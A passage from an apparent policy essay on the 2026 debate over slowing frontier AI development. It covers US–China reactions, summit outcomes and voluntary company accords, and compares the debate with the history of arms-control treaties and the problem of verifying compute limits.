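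Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, Amodei's main rivals, all endorsed the idea of slowing down. But on 13 September Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down too.

### Trump's answer

That day Trump told reporters on a trip to Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins." The next day he posted on Truth Social that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," and that "the only one that is happy about it is China." He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third rejection of safety rules in three days.

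In the post, Trump said that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. He also came close to the loyalty charge by writing of a conspiracy that pleased China. He did not say that China had organised or paid for the conspiracy, and he offered no evidence that it had.

Two days later, the British website UnHerd published a fuller argument, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). Leavy thought Amodei's plan threatened both ways to win the AI race, which were to reach superintelligence first or to own the open-weight models that the rest of the world builds on. Amodei wanted someone to be answerable for each model and able to withdraw it, but anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw the copies. Leavy wrote that China already led in open-weight models and that users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in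 six months.

The charge has some force because the average American lead, about seven months, is shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. If only the democracies slowed down by that much and China's progress continued at the same rate, Chinese companies would take the lead.

But China's progress might not continue at the same rate. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, through published methods and distillation, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. Amodei's proposed restrictions on chips and data centres would slow them further. Nobody knows by how much, and a company that only follows today could learn to lead if it had two years. Leavy's point about open models is harder to answer, because developers who have built products on Qwen would have little reason to switch back.

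### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government appeared unhappy with the essay. Asked about it on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo did not say whom the plan would benefit.

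Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial said the essay's true aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development" and to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology." Xiang Ligang, an expert the paper interviewed, made the point more carefully. He said Amodei accepted that pacing AI would need Chinese cooperation, yet advocated restrictions meant to slow China down and openly sought to widen the American lead.

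Within three days, the American president said that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI, and a Chinese state newspaper said that the plan would preserve American dominance. The plan could not leave each country ahead of the other, but the critics were mostly reacting to different parts of it, and both had grounds for their objections. The second step, taken alone, would slow only American companies and their allies. The third step would mean China accepting a limit while it was short of computing power, if the chip restrictions stayed in place. That objection is a version of the relative-gains charge.

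The editorial's weakest point was its claim about Washington. Amodei is a private citizen whom the president had just attacked, and the American government had rejected his plan before most Chinese newspapers commented on it. The chip controls, however, were American policy. Four days before the essay appeared, American security agencies had accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) records. China had rejected the accusation. A reader in Beijing could easily have taken the agencies' advisory and the essay for parts of one campaign.

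Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, said Beijing would ask "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wanted its help on safety while restricting its access to computing power. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter to The Straits Times, added that nobody should expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. Amodei may have used this language to show Americans that he was not soft on China, but it did little to persuade Trump and gave Chinese critics their best quotations.

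Some Chinese engineers distrusted Anthropic. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translated a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Liu expected AI to match his skill within six months to a year, but he kept working because, he wrote, other companies' models would develop all the same if he slacked off. American executives had been defending their speed with the same reasoning.

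### Objections that had little to do with China

David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, or using rules to protect an established company from newer competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can more easily afford extensive testing. Sacks also argued that AI companies were free to slow down whenever they liked, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He suspected that they were also worried about lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

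Sacks was right that a company acting alone needed no permission to slow down. Amodei's second step, however, required competitors to agree on how fast to improve their products, and antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" for this reason and would need government support. Altman also asked the government to help arrange a joint slowdown. To slow down together, the companies therefore did need permission, or at least a promise that nobody would prosecute them for cooperating.

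Sacks's advice is also hard to reconcile with Trump's argument. If slowing down helps China overtake the United States, it does so whether a company chooses it or the law requires it. By supporting a voluntary slowdown, Sacks implied that he either did not expect one or did not think it would make the country lose its lead.

Others doubted the companies' motives without accusing them of serving either country. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, who called the essay "self-serving editorializing" by a company trying to hold on to "a vanishing market lead." Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. During a live telephone call to Nvidia's Jensen Huang at a conference on 14 September, he also called the warnings "a hoax" and said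 that robots would not take over the world.

Trump's claim that he already had enough power over AI companies was partly true. Garekar reports that in June the administration blocked two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law because the United States had no federal law written for AI safety. A president can stop a particular model this way, but only if he wants to, and doing so does not coordinate several companies.

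### The September summit

Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Washington on 24 September. Altman told Fortune that the two leaders could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI safety. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA, thought any agreement was "a long way" off because the governments had not yet settled basic questions such as which models to test and how.

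Two days before the summit, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify one another's promises. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which weakened the usual claim that no company can risk slowing down.

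On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that AI would be a big subject but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is," and that China took the same position. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control." *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had already held their first talks on AI that week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

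Trump's post is hard to reconcile with his remark ten days earlier that China was happy about the campaign against AI. The two are consistent only if Beijing wanted Americans to slow down while accepting no limit itself. That is possible, but it is not what Chinese officials were saying, and Xi's main requests for the visit included relaxing the chip controls.

The White House published the results late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, to open a channel for communicating about incidents, and to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for it. The White House did not explain what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report.

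### An accord without a slowdown

On 29 September Trump brought the heads of the leading American AI companies to the White House to sign a one-page accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding," and the companies would police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) also describes it as voluntary.

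Amodei said the accord was only "a start," while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord resembled the first of Amodei's three steps but left out the other two. It didn't require any company to delay a model, so critics had little to call a gift to China. The California and New York laws of 2025 had also passed without requiring delays.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. Trump said they had agreed that AI needed some joint guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and that the Chinese account instead referred to keeping AI under human control,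 the phrase Xi had used in September.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no mention of it in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer must approve every strike, or only that an officer has approved the software.

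Washington had also tightened its chip rules on data centres abroad just before the meeting, but Xi still came to Shenzhen. The two governments could evidently discuss AI safety while the United States restricted China's computing power, though they had not yet discussed any limit that would make the restriction matter.

### New proposals in November

The same month, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listing five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He again opposed a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first,"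 and wanted to keep the export controls. He praised the new incident channel with China.

The waiting period is the easiest part for critics to turn into a charge of helping China. Three successive 90-day waits would add up to about nine months, more than enough to erase the average American lead if companies did nothing useful in the meantime and Chinese companies did not have to wait. Two 60-day waits would total four months. Sacks's objection did not depend on this calculation. According to Axios, he called the November plan regulatory capture, as he had in September.

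On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Brockman had earlier helped launch a political fund that used the China argument, so his support made it harder to present such limits as the idea of people who don't care about China.

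OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the score misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, because companies could hold their scores steady while improving their models through other kinds of training. The disagreement also matters for China, since a limit that American companies can evade would be a poor one to offer a rival.

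The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also spoke on 30 November, calling on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Burnham's language on human control is close to Xi's. Governments will find the compact easier to sign than a limit on computing power, and for the same reason it may restrain them less.

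### What governments and companies have agreed

By 5 December neither the United States nor China had accepted any limit on how fast its companies could develop AI.

| Measure | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI between the United States and China | Agreed. Both governments confirm that they planned talks and held a first round |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed, according to the White House, which has not defined an incident |
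| Outside evaluators and board oversight at six American companies | Agreed by the companies, with no legal force |
| Joint guardrails on AI | Reported by Trump, with no terms |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Reported by Bessent, but missing from the written statements |
| A legal waiting period and government power to block training | Proposed by Amodei and opposed by Sacks |
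| Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Proposed by OpenAI, with no agreed way to measure them |
| The Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain for 2027 |
| A general slowdown ordered or arranged by Washington | Rejected by Trump |
| A slowdown on Amodei's terms | Attacked by Chinese officials and state media |

### How much the charge explains

The charge of helping a rival does not fully explain why Trump opposed a slowdown, though he mentioned China almost every time he rejected one. It explains why the United States should not slow down alone, but not why he did not ask Xi, who was standing next to him on 24 September, whether China would slow down too. A president worried mainly about losing the lead would have had some interest in the answer. Trump had said that morning that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

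Trump also had reason to refuse because he thought the danger was a hoax and regarded AI as central to the economy and to his own legacy. Amodei was unusually badly placed to persuade him, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In May, Musk was among those who spoke to Trump before Trump postponed an order on testing models. In September Musk agreed with Amodei and Trump still refused, which suggests that Trump's dislike of regulation mattered more than who was lobbying him.

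Congress could have acted without him, but its members were divided and facing midterm elections. Blocking a treaty takes 34 senators, but opponents of a slowdown did not have to recruit anyone, because without a bill or an agreement the companies would carry on. The charge that China would gain helped them defend their position, but it did not have to change any votes.

The charge probably counted for more in Beijing, because Amodei's plan did ask China to cooperate while still being denied chips. Independently of his essay, the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on managing AI risks, and Triolo believed that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. Even so, Chinese leaders had reasons to reject a slowdown on any terms. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi saw AI as a "once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape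 the technological balance of power." Nobody has yet offered Xi a slowdown that would also relax the chip controls, so it is impossible to say which objection would have stopped him.

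## What decided whether the charge blocked an agreement

Each of the fourteen proposals below would have limited a weapon or technology either in both a country and its rival, or in one country in the hope that its rival would follow. The list excludes export controls and domestic AI laws because no rival has to accept them.

| Proposal | Main form of the charge | Proposer | Endorsers and side payments | Verification | Events abroad | Approval needed | Outcome |
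|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Naval Treaty (Japan), 1930 | Relative gains, loyalty | Hamaguchi, a dove | The elder statesman Saionji; money for new ships | No inspectors needed | Quiet | Cabinet and Privy Council | Ratified; Japan left after 1936 |
| Stevenson's test halt, 1956 | Cheating, overtaking | Stevenson, a dove out of office | None | No inspectors | Bulganin's letter, Suez, Hungary | The president | Failed; Eisenhower halted tests in 1958 |
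| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Cheating, relative gains | Kennedy, a moderate dove | Joint Chiefs, Jackson, Dirksen; four safeguards | No inspectors needed | Thaw after the Cuban crisis | Two-thirds of the Senate | Approved 80–19 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972–74 | Hardly made | Nixon, a hawk | None needed | None | Détente | Two-thirds of the Senate | Approved unanimously |
| SALT I, 1972 | Relative gains | Nixon, a hawk | Joint Chiefs; Trident and the B-1 | Satellites | Détente | Two-thirds of the Senate; both houses for the Interim Agreement | Approved 88–2 in the Senate |
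| SALT II, 1979 | Relative gains, cheating | Carter, a dove | Joint Chiefs but no hawkish senator; the MX, a larger defence budget | Satellites and listening posts | Cuba, Iran, Afghanistan | Two-thirds of the Senate | No vote |
| Nuclear freeze, 1982–83 | Relative gains, cheating, loyalty | Citizens' groups, mostly doves | Churches | Hard for weapons production | Hostile relations with Moscow | The president | Failed |
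| INF Treaty, 1987–88 | Cheating | Reagan, a hawk | Kissinger, with reservations; no side payment | Inspectors for 13 years | Gorbachev | Two-thirds of the Senate | Approved 93–5 |
| START II (Russia), 1993–2000 | Relative gains | Yeltsin, a dove, then Putin, a hawk | The defence minister; money for nuclear forces | Inspectors | Bombing of Iraq and Yugoslavia | Half of the Duma | Approved 288–131; never took effect |
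| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Cheating | Clinton, a dove | Retired chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, Dole; 28 conditions | Inspectors | Quiet | Two-thirds of the Senate | Approved 74–26 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Cheating | Clinton, a dove | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but six former defence secretaries against; six safeguards | 321 stations, inspectors | Chinese espionage inquiry | Two-thirds of the Senate | Rejected 48–51 |
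| Moscow Treaty, 2002–03 | Hardly made | Bush, a hawk | Joint Chiefs; no side payment | None of its own | Good relations with Russia | Two-thirds of the Senate | Approved 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Relative gains | Obama, a dove | Corker, a serving general, former Republican secretaries of state; $85 billion | Inspectors | Georgia war of 2008 | Two-thirds of the Senate | Approved 71–26 |
| Slowing frontier AI, 2026 | Overtaking; relative gains in Beijing | Amodei, a hawk on China | Rival chief executives; tighter chip controls | None agreed | Trump–Xi summits | The president | Trump refused |

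Some of the labels are debatable. John F. Kennedy warned of a supposed Soviet lead in missiles when he ran for president in 1960, so he was a less obvious dove than Jimmy Carter.

Support from the head of government distinguishes the proposals that succeeded from those that failed better than any other factor in the table. American presidents opposed Stevenson's halt, the freeze and the AI slowdown, and all three failed. Of the eleven proposals that a president or prime minister backed, nine won approval at home. The pattern is partly a matter of definition, since only governments can sign treaties.

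### Why a dove's word proves little

When a president proposes a treaty, senators have to judge whether the rival will keep it, and most of them know less than the president does. Kreps and colleagues built a formal model of this problem. A politician's payoff in the model is

(1 − m) + g · m / (m + r)

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to military effort, and r is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's portion of the two sides' combined effort, which stands for its power in disputes, multiplied by g, the value the politician places on that power. More hawkish politicians have a higher g.

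Suppose the home country spends 0.24, the rival spends 0.16, and a treaty would cut these to 0.18 and 0.12. If both comply, the home country keeps its 60 percent share of the combined effort and saves 6 percent of its resources. If the rival cheats and stays at 0.16, the home country still saves that 6 percent, but its share falls to about 53 percent.

| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
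|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 1.44) | 1.62 | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| Dove (g = 0.66) | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.17 |

The hawk gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, while the dove gains either way, though barely if the rival cheats. In their appendix, Kreps and colleagues derive a politician's preferred effort as √(g·r) − r. This is 0.32 for the hawk, more than the country spends now, and about 0.165 for the dove, who therefore wants deep cuts whatever the rival does. A senator who sees the hawk sign can infer that the hawk expects the rival to comply, but can't infer this from the dove's signature, even if the dove is honest and the treaty is good.

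A hawk's endorsement can supply the missing information even if it is given in return for a concession. Suppose a senator from the other party, also with a g of 1.44, would lose 0.10 by giving the president a victory. If the rival is going to comply, the treaty itself is worth 0.06 to the senator, so a concession worth 0.04 is enough to win the senator's support. If the rival is going to cheat, the senator loses 0.04 from the treaty and needs a concession worth 0.14. Colleagues who see the senator accept the smaller concession can conclude that the treaty is safe.

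In practice, the concessions senators demand are harder to interpret. Sam Nunn's demand for more defence spending in 1979, as Soviet conduct looked worse, fits the model. But Barack Obama also had to concede more after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections, though nothing about Russia had changed. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that a partisan senator and a hawkish one behave identically in their model. An observer therefore cannot tell from a vote against New START whether the senator feared Russia or wanted Obama to fail.

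The model also assumes that the endorser knows whether the rival will comply. Real experts often disagreed or were wrong. Paul Nitze knew as much about missiles as anyone in Washington, but Soviet archives later contradicted much of the case he and his allies made against SALT II.

The model implies that a very dovish president has to offer so much to win endorsements that total military effort can end up higher than under a moderate one, even though the treaty's cuts are deeper. It also implies that as the parties move apart, doves have more reason to use executive agreements to avoid the Senate. Kreps and colleagues add that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered, perhaps because it expected arms control to push effort into other areas.

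### How voters judge hawks and doves

Voters face the same shortage of information as senators. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, modelled two states that do not know each other's preferences and try over two periods to learn whether cooperation can work. He also noted that a hawkish party's leader who pursues diplomacy moves toward the middle, where most voters are, which can win votes as well as reassure people.

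Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. They ran one in April and May 2017 on a representative sample of 1,200 American citizens (Mattes and Weeks 2018). Respondents read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were tense and the Arctic was a flashpoint. The survey randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled Arctic exercises, and the other half read that he had changed nothing.

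Conciliation raised disapproval of the dovish president by 35 percentage points and of the hawkish one by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. When China took advantage, they punished both presidents, but the dove more. When China responded with friendship, they rewarded the hawk and still penalised the dove. Respondents said they judged the hawk more favourably because they were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and because they saw a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

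The 23 points probably overstate the advantage in a treaty debate. President Richards made a concession with no promise from China in return, much like the one Adlai Stevenson proposed in 1956. Mutual limits are far more popular than one-sided concessions, as polls on the nuclear freeze showed, even though the freeze's best-known advocates were doves. Job approval also predicts Senate votes only loosely, since few voters follow treaties closely.

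### Leaders who do not face voters

In a democracy, doves struggle to win public support for the agreements they want, and the hawks who could win it seldom want an agreement. Goldfien argues that this trade-off mostly disappears where voters cannot remove the leader, because an autocratic dove can pursue peace without proving anything to the public. The best pairing for an agreement would then be a hawk from a democracy and a dove from an autocracy, such as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

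Goldfien's other case is the peace between Egypt and Israel. Anwar Sadat took power in Egypt in 1970 and within months surprised American diplomats with a detailed proposal for an accord with Israel. When he decided to fly to Jerusalem in November 1977, security men broke up student protests. When foreign ministers resigned over his diplomacy, he carried on without them. Menachem Begin, the hard-liner whom Israelis had elected that year, had to persuade the public and parliament. Just before parliament voted on the 1978 Camp David accords, 78 percent of Israelis supported the concessions to Egypt. In 1975, before Begin's election, Sadat had complained that Israel lacked a leader who could guide the public. Mao Zedong had similarly told Richard Nixon that he preferred to deal with rightists.

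Autocrats still answer to generals and party elders, but Goldfien argues that these people already know a good deal about the rival and do not need a hawk's endorsement. Japan in 1930 is a difficult case for this argument. Admiral Kato's staff knew the American fleet in detail but opposed the London treaty because they wanted a different policy toward the United States. Leaders who can sign an agreement may also be in danger afterwards. Soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, and hard-liners in the Soviet government tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991.

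Russia's approval of START II fits Goldfien's theory poorly too. Vladimir Putin was a hawk, but the deputies who gave him his majority were mostly obeying him rather than trusting his judgement. Goldfien calls the theory probabilistic and suggests testing it on all rivalries. That would help, because both of his cases are successes and so cannot show how often the same pairing of leaders fails.

A hawkish opposition may even help a dovish leader negotiate abroad. Clare (2014) argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that foreign governments concede more to doves who face hawkish opponents, to keep those doves in office. Washington gave Boris Yeltsin a later deadline under START II to help him get the treaty through the Duma. But in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev refused to add a single inspection visit to help Kennedy.

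### Where each explanation fails

Nixon, Reagan, George W. Bush and Putin, the hawks in the table who held office, won domestic approval for every agreement they submitted. But Bill Clinton won approval for one treaty and failed to win it for another within thirty months, so reputation alone cannot explain the results. Gerald Ford belonged to the more hawkish party and still shelved a nearly finished SALT II when Reagan attacked him from the right. In 2026 Amodei's support for chip controls did not stop Trump from dismissing his plan.

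Hawks may also do well because they sign better treaties, as Reagan did with the INF Treaty. Kreps and colleagues compare the Moscow Treaty with New START to separate the effect of the president from that of the terms. The comparison favours their theory, but it does not fully separate the two, because relations with Russia had worsened in the meantime and New START included new inspection rules for senators to question.

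Endorsers explain the outcomes better. Every contested treaty that passed the Senate had the support of a general or a known hawk. Carter never got Nunn to declare his support, and in 1999 Richard Lugar and James Schlesinger came out against the test ban. But endorsers may be responding to a treaty's merits, in which case their endorsement reflects the result more than it causes it. Lugar, for example, had real objections to the test ban's text. Money also failed to win over some opponents. Japan's navy took its new ships and kept opposing the London treaty, and Jon Kyl turned down Obama's offer.

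Verification explains little about how senators voted. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and the Moscow Treaty had none of its own, yet no senator voted against either. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which had far more monitoring than either. Negotiators tend to write elaborate inspection rules when trust is low, and those rules give critics something specific to attack. Inspectors probably helped most with the INF Treaty, where they left Jesse Helms with little evidence for his claim that Moscow could cheat.

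Crises abroad do not fully explain which agreements failed. They ended Carter's hopes of ratifying SALT II and twice led the Duma to postpone its vote on START II. But the Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the INF Treaty while Soviet troops were still leaving Afghanistan. It rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999 without any comparable crisis.

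The two-thirds rule changed fewer outcomes than its reputation suggests. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty did not even get a simple majority. Only SALT II might have passed under a lower threshold, if Edward Rowny was right that it had about 55 votes. The rule had more effect on the conditions attached to approval. Clinton accepted most of Helms's conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention because he needed the votes of a dozen or more Republicans beyond a bare majority.

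Endorsers and events together explain more than either does alone, because a slow search for endorsers leaves time for events to intervene. Of the seven agreements in the table that the Senate approved, five got their votes within a year of signature, and the chemical and biological weapons treaties took longer. SALT II might also have got its vote within a year if Carter had found his endorser by August 1979. But delay may itself be a result of weak support, since leaders postpone votes they expect to lose.

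### Agreements that nobody reached

Fourteen cases are too few to separate this many explanations, and twelve of them concern American decisions. The sample also excludes most of the proposals that leaders dropped in advance. Nixon did not pursue a ban on multiple warheads, partly because the Joint Chiefs opposed one. No president has asked the Senate to vote again on the test ban since 1999. If fear of the charge stopped many such proposals, the nine approvals in the table make the charge look weaker than it is.

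But agreements can also be missing for reasons unrelated to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why the world spends about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces when rivals could often keep the same balance for less. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, they argue, because a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. But a country may refuse that access because inspectors could also find weak defences or learn enough about a base to attack it.

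Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If no level of inspection does both, the two countries will not agree, however much an agreement would save them. The problem does not arise if spies and satellites can detect cheating without inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain which weapons governments limited between the world wars. Everyone could see a battleship under construction, so the naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors. Limiting aircraft would have required close inspection, because factories could switch between civilian and military work, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. Coe and Vaynman also find that better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded after an American proposal in 1964 to freeze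 long-range missiles had failed. In the INF talks, American officials first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept such visits themselves. They settled for narrower rules, including a sensor at a Soviet plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman treat domestic politics as mostly a consequence of this trade-off. In their view, hawks object because no government will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. The argument fits the years before 1963, when Moscow refused the inspections that American senators wanted. It cannot explain why the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, after governments had already agreed on the monitoring. Nor does it explain why Republicans who approved the Moscow Treaty resisted New START, which gave the United States more information about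 Russia. Secrecy probably kept more agreements from being signed than domestic accusations did, but the accusations probably caused more of the trouble after signing.

Political upheaval may also have mattered. Jane Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network (2026). Gorbachev's arrival in power fits this argument, as does the series of treaties around the Soviet collapse. SALT I is harder to fit, because Leonid Brezhnev had led the Soviet Union for more than seven years when he signed it.

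### Whether the charge tracked the truth

Critics' opposition was a poor guide to which rivals would cheat. The clearest evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union went on to violate. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, and its main remedy for a violation was a complaint to the United Nations Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Senate approved it without a dissenting vote in December 1974.

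At about that time, Soviet leaders were expanding their germ-weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

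American senators had little reason to look for problems with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1974. Nixon had given up germ weapons in 1969 without waiting for Moscow, so the treaty took away nothing the armed forces still wanted. Rejecting it would not have stopped the Soviet programme either. The Soviets did cheat, but a critic who predicted this would still have needed another reason to vote no.

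| Agreement | Charge of future cheating in the Senate | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Prominent | Stopped tests in the atmosphere; some underground tests leaked |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Minor | Built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that Moscow admitted in 1989 was a violation |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost absent | Broke it on a large scale |
| SALT II | Prominent | Largely kept the numerical limits |
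| INF Treaty | Confined to a small group | Destroyed its missiles; Russia later built a banned type |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Prominent | Syria kept and used sarin; Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack |

The Senate approved the germ-weapons and missile-defence treaties almost without opposition, and the Soviet Union broke both. It largely kept two agreements that critics attacked much harder. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception to this pattern, because its critics were loud and often right. Criticism may also have improved compliance, since fear of cheating helped keep underground explosions, the hardest to check, out of the 1963 test ban treaty.

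The other forms of the charge have a mixed record. Critics who said that the terms favoured the rival were right about START II but exaggerated Soviet advantages in 1963 and 1979. Japan's admirals, who made the same charge, overlooked how much the naval treaties restrained American shipyards. Critics who warned that the rival would overtake them were right about Soviet preparations to test in 1961 and about Chinese missiles under the INF Treaty. The charge of disloyalty was the least accurate, as the FBI's findings on the freeze movement showed.

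Critics also complain that governments are slow to act even when they find cheating. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that Washington avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process. The history of the INF Treaty supports this, since by the American account Russia had been testing the banned missile for about six years before Washington publicly accused it. The Sverdlovsk case supports it less, since American officials publicly raised the outbreak within a year.

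The germ-weapons treaty still has no inspectors. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement to add them, saying their visits would not catch cheats and could expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets.

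## What the record implies for agreements on AI safety

In 1963 negotiators answered most of the charge that the Soviet Union would cheat by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, because nobody could check those without inspectors. An AI agreement could also limit only what outsiders can check, but that is harder to identify. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

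### Limiting what outsiders can find

Most proposals therefore count computation, the number of operations that chips perform while training a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little less than some well-known models of 2025 needed. Other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

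To enforce either cap, governments would have to find existing chips, track new ones, and watch how their owners use them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding existing chips is the weakest of these steps. New chips are easier to track because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones, though this will change if Huawei expands. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

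The table shows how long a hidden site would need to break each cap. The descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The times are based on the assumption that an H100, a chip Washington barred from China in 2022, can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages half that speed in use.

| Hidden site, in H100 chips | What outsiders could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
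| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 8 months |
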